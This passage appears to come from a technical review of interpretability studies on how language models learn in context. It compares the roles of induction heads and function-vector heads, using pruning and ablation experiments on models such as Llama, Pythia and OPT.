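The OPT models had less training per parameter and lost less, which fits the undertraining explanation, but Pythia-12B does not fit it. Its developers trained it on about 300 billion tokens, or 25 per parameter, which is close to OPT-13B's ratio. Sun, Liu and colleagues found that deleting half of the weights with SparseGPT raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.59 to 11.02 for Pythia-12B and from 10.13 to 11.19 for OPT-13B. These are increases in loss of 0.25 and 0.10 nats. LLaMA-13B, which had three times as much training per parameter as Pythia, had an increase of 0.20 nats. Something other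 than undertraining must therefore make OPT easy to prune.

The results across ten models give no clear answer either. These are the shares of the original score that remain on the fitted curves with half of the model removed:

| Approximate size | OPT | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 67% | Llama-3.2-3B: 42% |
| 7 billion | 65% | Llama-7B: 63%; Llama-3.1-8B: 64% |
| 13 billion | 67% | Llama-13B: 59% |

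OPT keeps a larger share of its original score than Llama at 3 and 13 billion parameters, but the two hardly differ at 7 billion, even though Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on several times as much text as its predecessors. OPT also started with lower scores, so it had less to lose before falling to chance. After pruning, Llama-13B would still score slightly higher than OPT-13B, at 0.40 against 0.38.

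Each curve also combines SparseGPT with removing and narrowing layers, and Sengupta and colleagues used no examples in their prompts. Their results and the perplexities are about general robustness to pruning. They don't show whether a better-trained model can lose fewer weights before its in-context learning suffers.

There is also some evidence that longer training can make parts more dispensable. In Michel and colleagues' small translation model, for instance, many heads became removable only later in training. If a general procedure for learning from examples needs few parameters, as Jin's group conjecture, a fully trained model could also have many spare parameters.

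## Removing induction heads

Bansal's and Jin's groups chose what to remove by scoring heads, blocks or weights, without knowing what each one did. By contrast, researchers know roughly how induction heads work and can identify them on random text, without using the task. When Crosbie and Shutova removed the ten or so strongest induction heads from Llama-3-8B, about 1% of its heads, the model lost most of its ability to learn simple letter patterns from ten examples.

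### How an induction head finds the next token

When a text contains A B C and then A again, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. It relies on an earlier layer to do this, because how strongly a head attends from one token to another depends on the vectors of those two tokens, and B's vector doesn't initially show which token came before it.

An attention head in an earlier layer adds this information. At every position, it attends to the previous token and adds a trace of that token to the current token's vector:

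| Position | Token | What the earlier head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing useful |
| 2 | B | "follows A" |
| 3 | C | "follows B" |
| 4 | A | "follows C" |

At position 4, the induction head attends to tokens marked "follows A". Only the token at position 2 has this mark, so the head copies information about B from there, which makes B more probable as the next token.

This rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training, but it can also lead to wrong predictions. On the first page of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Olsson and colleagues found that a model got worse at predicting "Potter" there while its induction heads were forming in training, because it now predicted another "Dursley".

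An ordinary transformer needs at least two layers for this, since the mark must be in place before the induction head can use it. Olsson's group tested this by changing the design of the model. Each earlier token $j$ has a vector $k_j$, called its key, which determines how much attention it receives. They replaced it with a mixture of its own key and the previous token's:

$$k_j' = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1},$$

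where training sets $s$ between 0 and 1 for each head. One layer can then do both steps. Ordinary one-layer models never developed much of a token-loss difference, but a one-layer model with mixed keys did.

In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked the mechanism in two-layer models. Scherlis replaced a head's attention weights with a simple rule and measured how much of the damage from removing the head the rule avoided. For the earlier head, attending only to the previous token avoided 99% of the damage. For the induction head, attending to exact matches and to the first token of the text avoided about 65%, and also counting matches of two tokens in a row added another 10 percentage points. Exact matching therefore explains most, but not all, of what these induction heads do.

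The prefix-matching score measures how closely a head follows the rule. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, use a version with $N$ random tokens shown twice. If $a_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, the score is

$$I = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}.$$

For the sequence A B C D A B C D, the score is the average of the attention from the second A to the first B, from the second B to the first C, and from the second C to the first D. If these values were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score would be 0.8.

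Crosbie and Shutova scored attention heads on a sequence of 50 random tokens repeated four times. About 3% of Llama-3-8B's heads scored 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98. The score shows only that a head behaves like an induction head on random text. They did not check whether each high-scoring head depends on an earlier head in the way described above.

### Small models with and without feed-forward blocks

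Olsson and colleagues removed heads from models with one to six layers and 12 heads per layer. Some of these models had no feed-forward blocks. They set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured the change in token-loss difference on 10,000 texts.

They also kept the attention weights of all later heads fixed. They recorded the weights in a first run of the intact model, then reused them in a second run with the head's output removed. This measures the head's direct contribution, but not its effect on where later heads attend. If the earlier head no longer marks B, the induction head still attends to B, because its weights come from the first run. The earlier head can therefore look unimportant even if the induction head could not work without it.

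In the models without feed-forward blocks, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. Removing most of the other heads increased the difference. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of language or from the earlier text, so the earlier text helps more when a removal damages the general knowledge. For example, if the loss rises from 2.9 to 3.2 nats at the 50th token and from 2.5 to 2.7 at the 500th, the difference grows from 0.4 to 0.5, even though the model's predictions are worse at both positions.

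Feed-forward blocks make the results harder to interpret. In a model without them, and with fixed attention weights, the output is essentially a sum of one term per head, so removing a head subtracts only that head's term. A feed-forward block transforms the heads' combined output nonlinearly. Suppose two heads each add 2 to a number $x$, which starts at 0, and the block computes $\max(0, x-3)$. The block outputs 1 with both heads and 0 if either one is removed. Each head then seems responsible for the whole output, and the two effects add up to twice the total.

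Feed-forward blocks can distort the results in other ways. Removing a head may disrupt a block by shifting its usual input, even if the head did nothing useful. A block may also need only one of two heads and keep working when the other is removed.

Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong for small models without feed-forward blocks, but only medium for small models with them. They did not run a complete set of removals on their larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, because the number of heads and the compute needed for each run both grow with model size. Their main hypothesis was about large models, where their evidence came from correlations and from observing individual heads.

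The behaviour of one of those heads suggested that induction could go beyond copying. The prompt had lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. From each colon, the head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type, although those lines usually contained different words. It also had a high prefix-matching score on random text. But Olsson's group did not remove the head to test whether the model depended on it.

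### Ten heads in Llama-3-8B

Crosbie and Shutova removed induction heads from Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. In each model, they removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers, and did this for three random selections.

In three of the tasks, the model labels strings of letters "Foo" if they follow a pattern and "Bar" if they are random. The pattern is X H X H in the repetition task, V D D D in recursion and X B V B X in centre-embedding. Two other tasks use pairs of words. In one, the label is "Foo" for a fruit and an animal, and "Bar" for a piece of furniture and a profession. To prevent simple copying, the examples for "mango shark" could not include "mango monkey".

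Without examples, both models scored about 50% on the two-label tasks, the same as guessing, so nearly all accuracy above 50% comes from the examples. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy in per cent with ten examples.

| Task | Intact | 1% induction | 1% random | 3% induction | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
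| Centre-embedding | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Fruit and animal | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Vegetable and vehicle | 99.4 | 94.9 | 98.8 | 67.2 | 97.7 |

On the repetition task, removing 1% of the heads lowered the model's score by 31.6 points when they were induction heads and by 5.4 points when they were chosen at random. The intact model scored 41.3 points above guessing, so removing the induction heads eliminated about three quarters of what it had learned from the examples.

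The word tasks seem to depend much less on the top 1% of heads, but part of this may be a ceiling effect. With five examples, the intact model scored 83.1% on the fruit and animal task, and removing these heads lowered its score by 11 points, compared with 3.2 points with ten examples. With ten examples, the model may have favored the correct answer by such a wide margin on most questions that the margin could shrink without changing its answers.

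InternLM2-20B depended less on its strongest induction heads. Removing the top 1% of heads lowered its accuracy on the repetition task from 88.1% to 73.4%. Removing the top 3%, about 69 heads, lowered it only slightly further, to 72.5%, which is still more than 22 points above guessing.

Taking the random heads from the same layers as the induction heads affected the results. In another set of runs, Crosbie and Shutova replaced the outputs with zeros instead of averages and took the random heads from any layer except the last. Removing 3% of random heads then barely affected Llama's accuracy on the repetition task (91.2%), whereas the layer-matched control lowered it to 79.7%. Zeros usually do more damage than averages, so the choice of layers is the likelier explanation for the difference. Other heads in the same layers as the induction heads seem to be more important than average for this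 task, so taking random heads from any layer would have exaggerated the contrast between removing induction heads and removing random ones.

The main result was almost the same whether the removed heads were replaced with zeros or with averages. With 1% of the induction heads removed, Llama scored 59.5% on the repetition task using zeros and 59.7% using averages.

### How a model can lose 113% of its benefit

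Crosbie and Shutova also tested Llama on ordinary language tasks, which it can often do without examples. They therefore measured the ICL benefit of ten examples. The table gives this benefit in percentage points, calculated from their accuracies. The task in SST-2 is to classify a film review as positive or negative, in ETHOS to decide whether a comment contains hate speech, and in WIC to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

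| Task | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 22.1 | 8.0 | 19.5 |
| WIC | 10.2 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| ETHOS | 10.2 | 10.6 | 7.7 |
| RTE | 8.3 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| SST-2 | 2.2 | −0.3 | 2.4 |
| BoolQ | 1.8 | 1.5 | 5.2 |

On SUBJ, the benefit from examples fell by 14.1 points, or 64%, while accuracy without examples hardly changed. This is good evidence that the model uses these heads to learn from examples. ETHOS is an exception, because removing random heads reduced the benefit there but removing induction heads did not.

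Crosbie and Shutova report that removing induction heads reduced the benefit of examples on SST-2 by 113%. The intact model scored 94.6% with examples and 92.4% without, a benefit of 2.2 points. After the removal, it scored 92.5% with examples and 92.8% without, so the examples made it slightly worse. The benefit had fallen by 2.5 points, more than the original 2.2.

The percentage is large mainly because the original benefit was small. It also depends heavily on how the heads are removed and how many. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros left a benefit of 0.8 points, and removing 3% of the heads instead of 1% left a benefit of 0.7 points. The examples may have become less useful, but these numbers don't show that the model had stopped using them.

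A version of SST-2 with the labels "Foo" and "Bar" instead of "Positive" and "Negative" provides much better evidence, because Llama could learn which label meant a good review only from the examples. Removing 1% of its induction heads lowered its accuracy from 94.0% to 70.7%, while removing random heads lowered it only to 93.0%. With the usual labels, removing the same induction heads lowered accuracy by only about two points. So Llama could still tell good reviews from bad ones, but was worse at learning which label to give them. InternLM2-20B scored 94.1% with the "Foo" and "Bar" labels, and removing the top 1% of its induction heads lowered that only to 93.4%.

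### Blocking one attention pattern

A head with a high prefix-matching score may also do other things, and removing the head stops those too. Attention knockout is more selective because it leaves the head in place and only prevents it from attending to certain tokens. It does this by setting the attention scores for those tokens to minus infinity before softmax turns the scores into weights.

Crosbie and Shutova blocked attention from each token to tokens that followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. For the final colon, which comes just before the answer, these include the labels that followed earlier colons. Suppose a head gives 0.7 of its attention to those labels, 0.2 to the new string and 0.1 to the first token. After the knockout, the labels get 0 and the other weights grow to 0.67 and 0.33, so the total is still 1.

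If a head matters for some unrelated reason, this should do little harm. In Llama, however, blocking the pattern in the top 1% of induction heads lowered accuracy on the repetition task from 91.3% to 65.3%. That is 26.0 points, against 31.6 for removing the heads altogether. On the two word tasks with ten examples, blocking the pattern in the top 3% caused a little over half as much damage as removing the heads. (Crosbie and Shutova's text gives 18.3 points as the largest drop from removing heads on these tasks, but that figure comes from the knockout. Removing the heads cost up to 32.2 points.)

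In InternLM2-20B, blocking the heads' attention pattern did more harm than removing the heads. With 3% of the heads affected, repetition accuracy was 61.2% after blocking and 72.5% after removal. Crosbie and Shutova infer that the heads depend on this pattern to work properly. The blocked heads may also mislead later layers, an effect called spoofing, because they add information from the wrong tokens, whereas removed heads add only their average output.

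The knockout is still stronger evidence than removal, because it connects the damage to particular links between tokens. But it doesn't fully isolate induction, because on the letter tasks it stopped the final colon from attending to any earlier label through these heads. A head that read the labels by some other method would also have failed. Crosbie and Shutova did not block an equal number of other links for comparison, and they used the knockout only on the letter and word tasks.

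The knockout also cannot rule out other mechanisms, a limit that Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge for both kinds of experiment. Some induction heads may also be function-vector heads, whose average output on a task helps restore correct answers when the labels in the examples are shuffled. The 2026 study *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* therefore left the strongest function-vector heads out of its ranking of induction heads. Removing the remaining induction heads still reduced few-shot accuracy, though removing function-vector heads reduced it more.

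### Heads that tell induction heads where to look

The simple rule is not enough when different tokens have followed the same token earlier in the text. After "San Antonio" and "San Francisco", an induction head at a third "San" could attend to "Antonio" or "Francisco", and the right choice depends on the rest of the text.

In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) studied in-context learning with random tokens arranged in repeated chunks. If the chunks are a b c, b c a and c b a, then c is followed by a in the second chunk and by b in the third, so a model has to recognise which chunk it is in to predict the next token.

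Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters all learned such sequences from the prompt. When Saanum and colleagues removed every induction head, the two smaller models fell to chance, while the largest did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

Some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the successor from the right chunk. To find out how, Saanum and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of each attention head to predict whether the current chunk was the same as the previous one. They called the heads that carried this information context-matching heads. One such head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model always attended to the preceding token, like the earlier head in the two-step mechanism.

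After this single head was removed, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed the current one, but it almost completely lost its ability to pick the right chunk. If the removed head had been the only source of marks like "follows A", the induction head should have stopped finding successors at all, so other heads presumably supplied those marks.

Saanum and colleagues suggest that several heads of this kind form a chain. One head adds a trace of A to B's vector, and a head in a later layer passes that vector on to C. Information about the wider context can reach the induction head this way. Removing all the strongest context-matching heads sharply reduced the models' prediction accuracy, while removing random heads reduced it much less.

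Experiments that remove the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores remove only part of the induction mechanism. A head that always attends to the preceding token scores close to zero, even if induction heads depend on it. Removing Crosbie and Shutova's top 1% of heads would therefore leave such heads in place, and their random control might sometimes remove them.

### Repeating a list in order

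Bajaj and colleagues tested a task close to the one that defines induction heads. The models saw lists of 14 letters, each list followed by a copy, and then had to copy a new list. The researchers measured how often a model, after recalling one letter, continued with the next letter in the list. The intact models did so at least 97% of the time.

| Model | 50 induction heads removed | 50 random heads removed | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
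|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Removing 50 induction heads did more damage than removing 50 random heads in all four models, and the difference was very large in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With 100 removed, random heads did nearly as much damage as induction heads in some models and more in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Random heads also did more damage in the base Llama model with 25 removed, where the result was 0.46 without random heads and 0.54 without induction heads. The random heads came from outside the 300 with the highest induction scores, so these reversals are unlikely to be due to strong induction heads in the control.

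The results fit the mechanism well, but copying a list is almost exactly what the prefix-matching score measures, so they are weaker evidence about tasks where the model has to work out a rule, such as how to label a new string of letters.

### Better at one label and worse at the other

In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) repeated Crosbie and Shutova's tasks on Llama-3.1-8B and reported the results separately for strings with and without a pattern. Removing the top 3% of induction heads (31 heads) made the model better at recognising random strings. On the repetition task with ten examples, the share of these strings it labelled correctly rose by 14.5 percentage points.

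But the share of patterned strings that the model labelled correctly fell by 76.7 points. Half of the strings had a pattern, so overall accuracy fell by about 31 points. Mostly, the model gave the label for a pattern less often, which raised its accuracy on random strings. With five examples, accuracy rose by 36.7 points on random strings and fell by 64.3 on patterned ones, so overall accuracy still fell by about 14 points.

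Doan and colleagues also report that performance collapsed after they removed just three heads. The drops they give, 75.4 to 76.7 points on letter tasks and 53.1 to 63.2 on word tasks, closely match their results for removing the top 3% of heads, or about 31. They also write in their conclusion that removing 1% of the heads, about ten, caused only modest drops. The collapse may therefore have required removing closer to 31 heads than three.

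Doan and colleagues also found that the task needs parts of the feed-forward blocks. They looked for neurons, the numbers inside a block between its two matrices, that became more active when a model started repeating itself. Setting 250 of these to zero in the last fifth of the layers (the whole model has 458,752 neurons) lowered accuracy on patterned strings by 38 to 68 points with ten examples. Removing the induction heads as well brought the drop above 90 points on three of the five tasks. The researchers propose that induction heads detect the pattern and then activate these neurons. The results are consistent with this, but also with the heads and neurons contributing to the answer by partly separate routes.

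*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the strongest induction head from small open models and measured how much worse they became at completing a repeated sequence, using 24 random heads as a control. Removing the feed-forward block in the same layer did about as much damage or more. In Pythia-70M, removing the block lowered the score by 2.16, while removing the head lowered it by 1.41. Even simple copying therefore depended on more than the induction head, though the block isn't necessarily more important for its size, since it is much larger than a head.

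## Induction heads compared with function-vector heads

Some of the induction heads that Crosbie and Shutova removed may have mattered for a reason other than copying. In February 2025, Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output carries information about which task the examples demonstrate. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads were kept.

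### A vector that triggers a task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads whose output identifies a task regardless of the particular examples. They used prompts with correct examples and prompts with shuffled answers. Their prompts had ten examples each, but three are enough to show the difference:

```
Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Peru: Lima, Egypt:
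Greece: Lima, China: Athens, Peru: Beijing, Egypt:
```

The second prompt still shows that the answers are capital cities, but not how they relate to the countries.

Let $a_h(p)$ be the vector that head $h$ adds at the last token of prompt $p$. The first step is to average this vector over a set $P_t$ of correct prompts for task $t$:

$$\bar{a}_h^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_h(p).$$

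The second step is to run the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$, put the average in place of the head's own output, and measure how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rises:

$$S_h = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\; a_h := \bar{a}_h^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde{p}).$$

The head's function-vector score is the average of $S_h$ over many shuffled prompts and tasks.

Suppose a head adds (3, 1) on one correct prompt and (1, 1) on another, so its average is (2, 1). On the shuffled prompt above it adds (0, 1), and the model gives "Cairo" a probability of 0.30. If replacing (0, 1) with (2, 1) raises the probability to 0.34, the head scores 0.04 on that prompt. This would be a high score, since the best head in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, averaged about 0.053, and the best in Llama-2-70B about 0.037. Scores can also be negative, and *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*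 (2026) reports that some heads of this kind make the right answer less likely.

An induction head that copies a particular answer adds a different vector on each prompt, and averaging over prompts removes most of what is specific to any one of them. The score therefore mainly measures what a head adds on every correct prompt for the task.

Todd and colleagues then summed the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads, ten in GPT-J and 100 in Llama-2-70B. They called this sum the task's function vector and added it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives accuracy in per cent over six tasks, including naming capitals, translating into French and giving a word's opposite.

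| Model | Shuffled examples | With the vector | No examples | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

These figures count only questions that the model answers correctly with ten proper examples, so they measure how much of that performance the vector restores. The vector also works in ordinary sentences. After the words "The word 'x', means", GPT-J gave the opposite of x 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

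The vector is the same for every question in a task, so it can't contain the answer. It also can't work just by shifting one word's vector to another's. If a fixed shift $v$ turned every word into its opposite, then for a pair of opposites $w$ and $w'$,

$$w + v = w' \quad\text{and}\quad w' + v = w,$$

which gives $2v = 0$ and makes the two words identical. Later layers must therefore do the conversion, and the vector does lose nearly all its effect when it enters the stream late in the model.

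A few heads are therefore sufficient to start a task, but only removing them can show whether the intact model depends on them.

### Heads that rank high on both scores

Yin and Steinhardt studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama-2-7B. Each head's induction score was its prefix-matching score on 1,000 sequences of 50 random tokens shown twice. For function vectors, they randomly split 37 of the tasks from Todd and colleagues, using 26 to score the heads and 11 for testing. They added eight more test tasks, for a total of 19, each with 100 prompts of ten examples. Because no task was used for both scoring and testing, a head can't rank high just because of a quirk in a test task.

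These tasks suit the question much better than those used to test OPT-66B. GPT-J answered only 5.5% of Todd's questions correctly without examples, so nearly all of a model's few-shot accuracy on tasks like these comes from in-context learning.

In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. In the other five, the two groups shared 5% to 15% of their heads. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the two kinds are mostly distinct. That seems right, but the lack of overlap is weak evidence in the smaller models, because the top 2% is only two or three heads in Pythia-1B and one in Pythia-70M, compared with about 20 in a model with 1,024 heads. Two unrelated rankings would share only about 2% of their top heads, so an overlap of 5% to 15% is higher than chance.

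The two scores are correlated. In most of the models, the top function-vector heads scored at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads scored about as high for function vectors. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is a rank of roughly 50 to 100. A typical function-vector head therefore ranks too low to be among the top 20 induction heads, but removing the top 10% of induction heads will also remove many function-vector heads.

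### Ablation with exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt first removed between 1% and 20% of the heads in order of each score, replacing their outputs with averages. Removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models, but removing induction heads still did more damage than removing random ones. The difference between the two types shrank as they removed more heads. This would be expected if the two sets increasingly overlapped, and a count of the shared heads confirmed that they did.

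To separate the two kinds, they introduced what they call ablation with exclusion. For induction heads in a model with 1,024 heads, it works like this:

1. Rank all heads by function-vector score and set aside the top 2%, about 20 heads.
2. Rank the remaining heads by induction score.
3. Replace the outputs of the first $n$ heads in this ranking with their averages. Setting heads aside does not change $n$, so removing 5% always means 51 heads.
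4. Measure few-shot accuracy, and compare it with the intact model and with a model that has lost $n$ random heads.
5. Repeat the procedure with the two scores swapped.

Suppose the five strongest induction heads are A, B, C, D and E, in that order, and that B and D are also among the top function-vector heads. Removing three induction heads in the usual way takes out A, B and C. With exclusion, which skips heads that are in both groups, it takes out A, C and E. If accuracy drops in the first case but not in the second, the model probably needed B.

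In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The two kinds of head had similar effects in Pythia-70M, the smallest model, and the gap widened with model size. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that function-vector heads are the main drivers of few-shot learning, and that induction heads appeared important in earlier experiments because some of them also behaved like function-vector heads.

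However, the procedure protects only the top 2%. The function-vector heads it removes are weaker on induction than the top 20, but many of them probably still outrank 90% of the model's heads, so their importance doesn't show that function vectors can work without induction-like attention. In GPT-J, the ten strongest function-vector heads attended mainly to the answers in the examples, and three of them had prefix-matching scores between 0.31 and 0.56. The finding about induction heads is more robust, because many of the removed induction heads presumably had fairly high function-vector scores too, and removing them still did no more harm than removing random heads.

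When heads score high on both measures, Yin and Steinhardt attribute the damage from removing them to their function-vector role, but it could also come from their induction role. Crosbie and Shutova's attention knockout doesn't show which role is responsible, because on the letter tasks it blocked attention to the earlier labels, and function-vector heads also get their information from those labels.

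The function-vector ranking also has an advantage because it orders heads by their effect on the right answer in prompts with ten examples, the same kind of prompts used in the test. The induction ranking uses only attention on random tokens. This difference remains even when scoring and testing use separate tasks, so it would have been surprising if the function-vector heads had not mattered. That induction heads with such high prefix-matching scores mattered so little is more informative.

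Function-vector heads became more important relative to induction heads as the models grew, but their scores showed no clear trend with size. Scores were low in Llama-2-7B, even though removing its function-vector heads did more damage than removing its induction heads, as in the other models. This is possibly because the score measures how much a single head can restore on its own. If a larger model spreads the same information over more heads, each head could score low even though the group is essential.

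### The opposite result for token loss

Yin and Steinhardt repeated the removals with exclusion and measured token-loss difference on 10,000 texts. In models with more than 345 million parameters, the order reversed, and removing induction heads reduced the difference more than removing function-vector heads did. This gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, neither removal had much more effect than removing random heads.

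This accounts for much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues, whose case for induction heads rested on token-loss difference.

Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the most important reason, but they name two others: earlier studies did not control for the correlation between the scores, and some used only small models.

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found that 31.7% of the tokens in their training text completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same passage. An induction head could in principle predict all of these tokens by copying. The 500th token has ten times as much earlier text to copy from as the 50th, so losing the ability to copy should hurt predictions of the 500th token more.

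Removing function-vector heads could do more harm overall and still leave the token-loss difference alone. These are invented losses, in nats:

| | 50th token | 500th token | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Without function-vector heads | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Without induction heads | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

Removing the function-vector heads raises the loss at both positions, but the difference between the two losses doesn't show this. A small change in token-loss difference therefore doesn't mean that a group of heads is unimportant, even for predicting ordinary text.

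### How much copying can help on the test tasks

Yin and Steinhardt say that the right answer to each test question does not appear in the prompt. When the task is to name capitals, every answer in the examples is wrong for the new country, so copying one can at best produce the right kind of word. In Crosbie and Shutova's letter and word tasks, by contrast, "Foo" and "Bar" usually each appear several times among ten examples, so a model can succeed by copying the label of a suitable example. Copying by induction heads was probably less useful in Yin and Steinhardt's 19 test tasks, and this probably explains part of the disagreement. This is an inference, because neither study varied how useful copying was while removing the same heads.

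The contrast is also incomplete. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* repeated the comparison in October 2026 using 19 tasks. Some, such as choosing the first of five listed items or picking out an organisation's name, have the answer in the question itself. Another task is sorting news stories into four topics. If the topics are equally common, the right one appears among ten examples about 94% of the time. An average over all 19 tasks could hide a few on which induction heads matter.

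Şahin's group tested how much a model gains when the right answer appears among the examples. They gave a one-billion-parameter model five examples of each of 34 tasks that are supposed to require a new answer. Its average accuracy was 20.6%, and 15.1% when they excluded the right answer from the examples. On three tasks about whole sentences, accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.7%. Copying may not explain all of this drop, because when a task has only two labels, excluding the right one leaves every example with the wrong label, which could mislead even a model that learns well from examples.

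Saanum and colleagues used tasks at the other extreme, random token sequences in which the whole task is to copy the right earlier token. Removing the induction heads left two small models at chance. Running ablation with exclusion on the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks, which fall between the two extremes, would test whether the conclusion extends to tasks with repeated labels. It would extend if sparing the top function-vector heads preserved accuracy there too, but if accuracy still collapsed, the importance of each kind of head would depend on the task.

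### Whether one kind of head grows out of the other

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads of the seven Pythia models across eight checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Strong induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and strong function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or declined slightly, while function-vector scores climbed slowly until the end. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time the induction heads appeared and kept rising gradually. The early improvement came before strong function-vector heads existed, so induction heads could have caused it.

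Many of the heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. The heads that finished as the strongest induction heads had low function-vector scores throughout, so Yin and Steinhardt found no change from function-vector heads to induction heads.

The first of two proposed explanations is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. The model would learn the simpler induction mechanism first, and some heads would switch to a more effective one when it became available. This fits the order in which the two kinds of head appear during training, and the small effect of removing induction heads from a fully trained model. It doesn't explain the function-vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout training.

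The second explanation is that function-vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism. Their induction scores would then fall because their attention is divided among several functions, even though they still do induction. Yin and Steinhardt see a serious problem with this explanation, since removing function-vector heads without significant induction scores still hurts few-shot accuracy. But their objection is weaker than it first appears, because the removal spares only the top 2% of induction heads, and many of the heads it removes may still do some induction.

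To test the first explanation, Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still develop. Şahin and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They trained a billion-parameter model but left every token that completed a repeated pair out of the loss, so copying did little to reduce it. Only one of the model's 128 heads ever scored above 0.8 on prefix matching, whereas 12 did at some point in a normally trained model, mostly early in training. Leaving out the same number of random tokens did not reduce copying in this way. After 5,000 steps, that control model completed repeated random sequences 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the normally trained model and 13.3% for the model whose loss excluded repeated pairs.

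Function-vector heads formed anyway, and the model still relied on them. It scored 19.5% on the 34 tasks, close to the normal model's 20.6%, and did better than the normal model when the examples excluded the right answer (22.1% against 15.1%). Function-vector heads can therefore form without a sudden burst of strong induction heads. The training did not eliminate prefix matching entirely, so weaker induction might still be necessary. Both models also did poorly on many of the tasks, and the main comparison uses one training run of each.

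Şahin's group also measured token-loss difference in this experiment. In normal training it jumped when the model learned to copy, but in the model whose training rewarded copying less, it got worse over time even as few-shot accuracy improved. When the group calculated it only from tokens that copying could not predict, the jump in the normal model disappeared.

### A replication in models of up to 3 billion parameters

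*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* applied ablation with exclusion to newly trained models of about 360 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters. At each size, it compared an ordinary transformer with two variants. A grown model starts training with four layers and gets deeper by duplicating some of its layers. The copies then train separately. A looped model runs the same block of layers twice each time it processes a text. The three 3-billion-parameter models were trained on the same text in the same order, once each.

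The study ranked heads on 29 tasks and tested the models on 19 others, again with ten examples per prompt. It measured word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one rather than strict accuracy. In all three designs at the largest size, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads had the larger effect in reducing the token-loss difference. Yin and Steinhardt's main contrast therefore holds for models with different designs and training data.

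During training, few-shot performance in the 3-billion-parameter models improved while the token-loss difference shrank. The difference shrank because the models' predictions improved faster for early tokens than for late ones.

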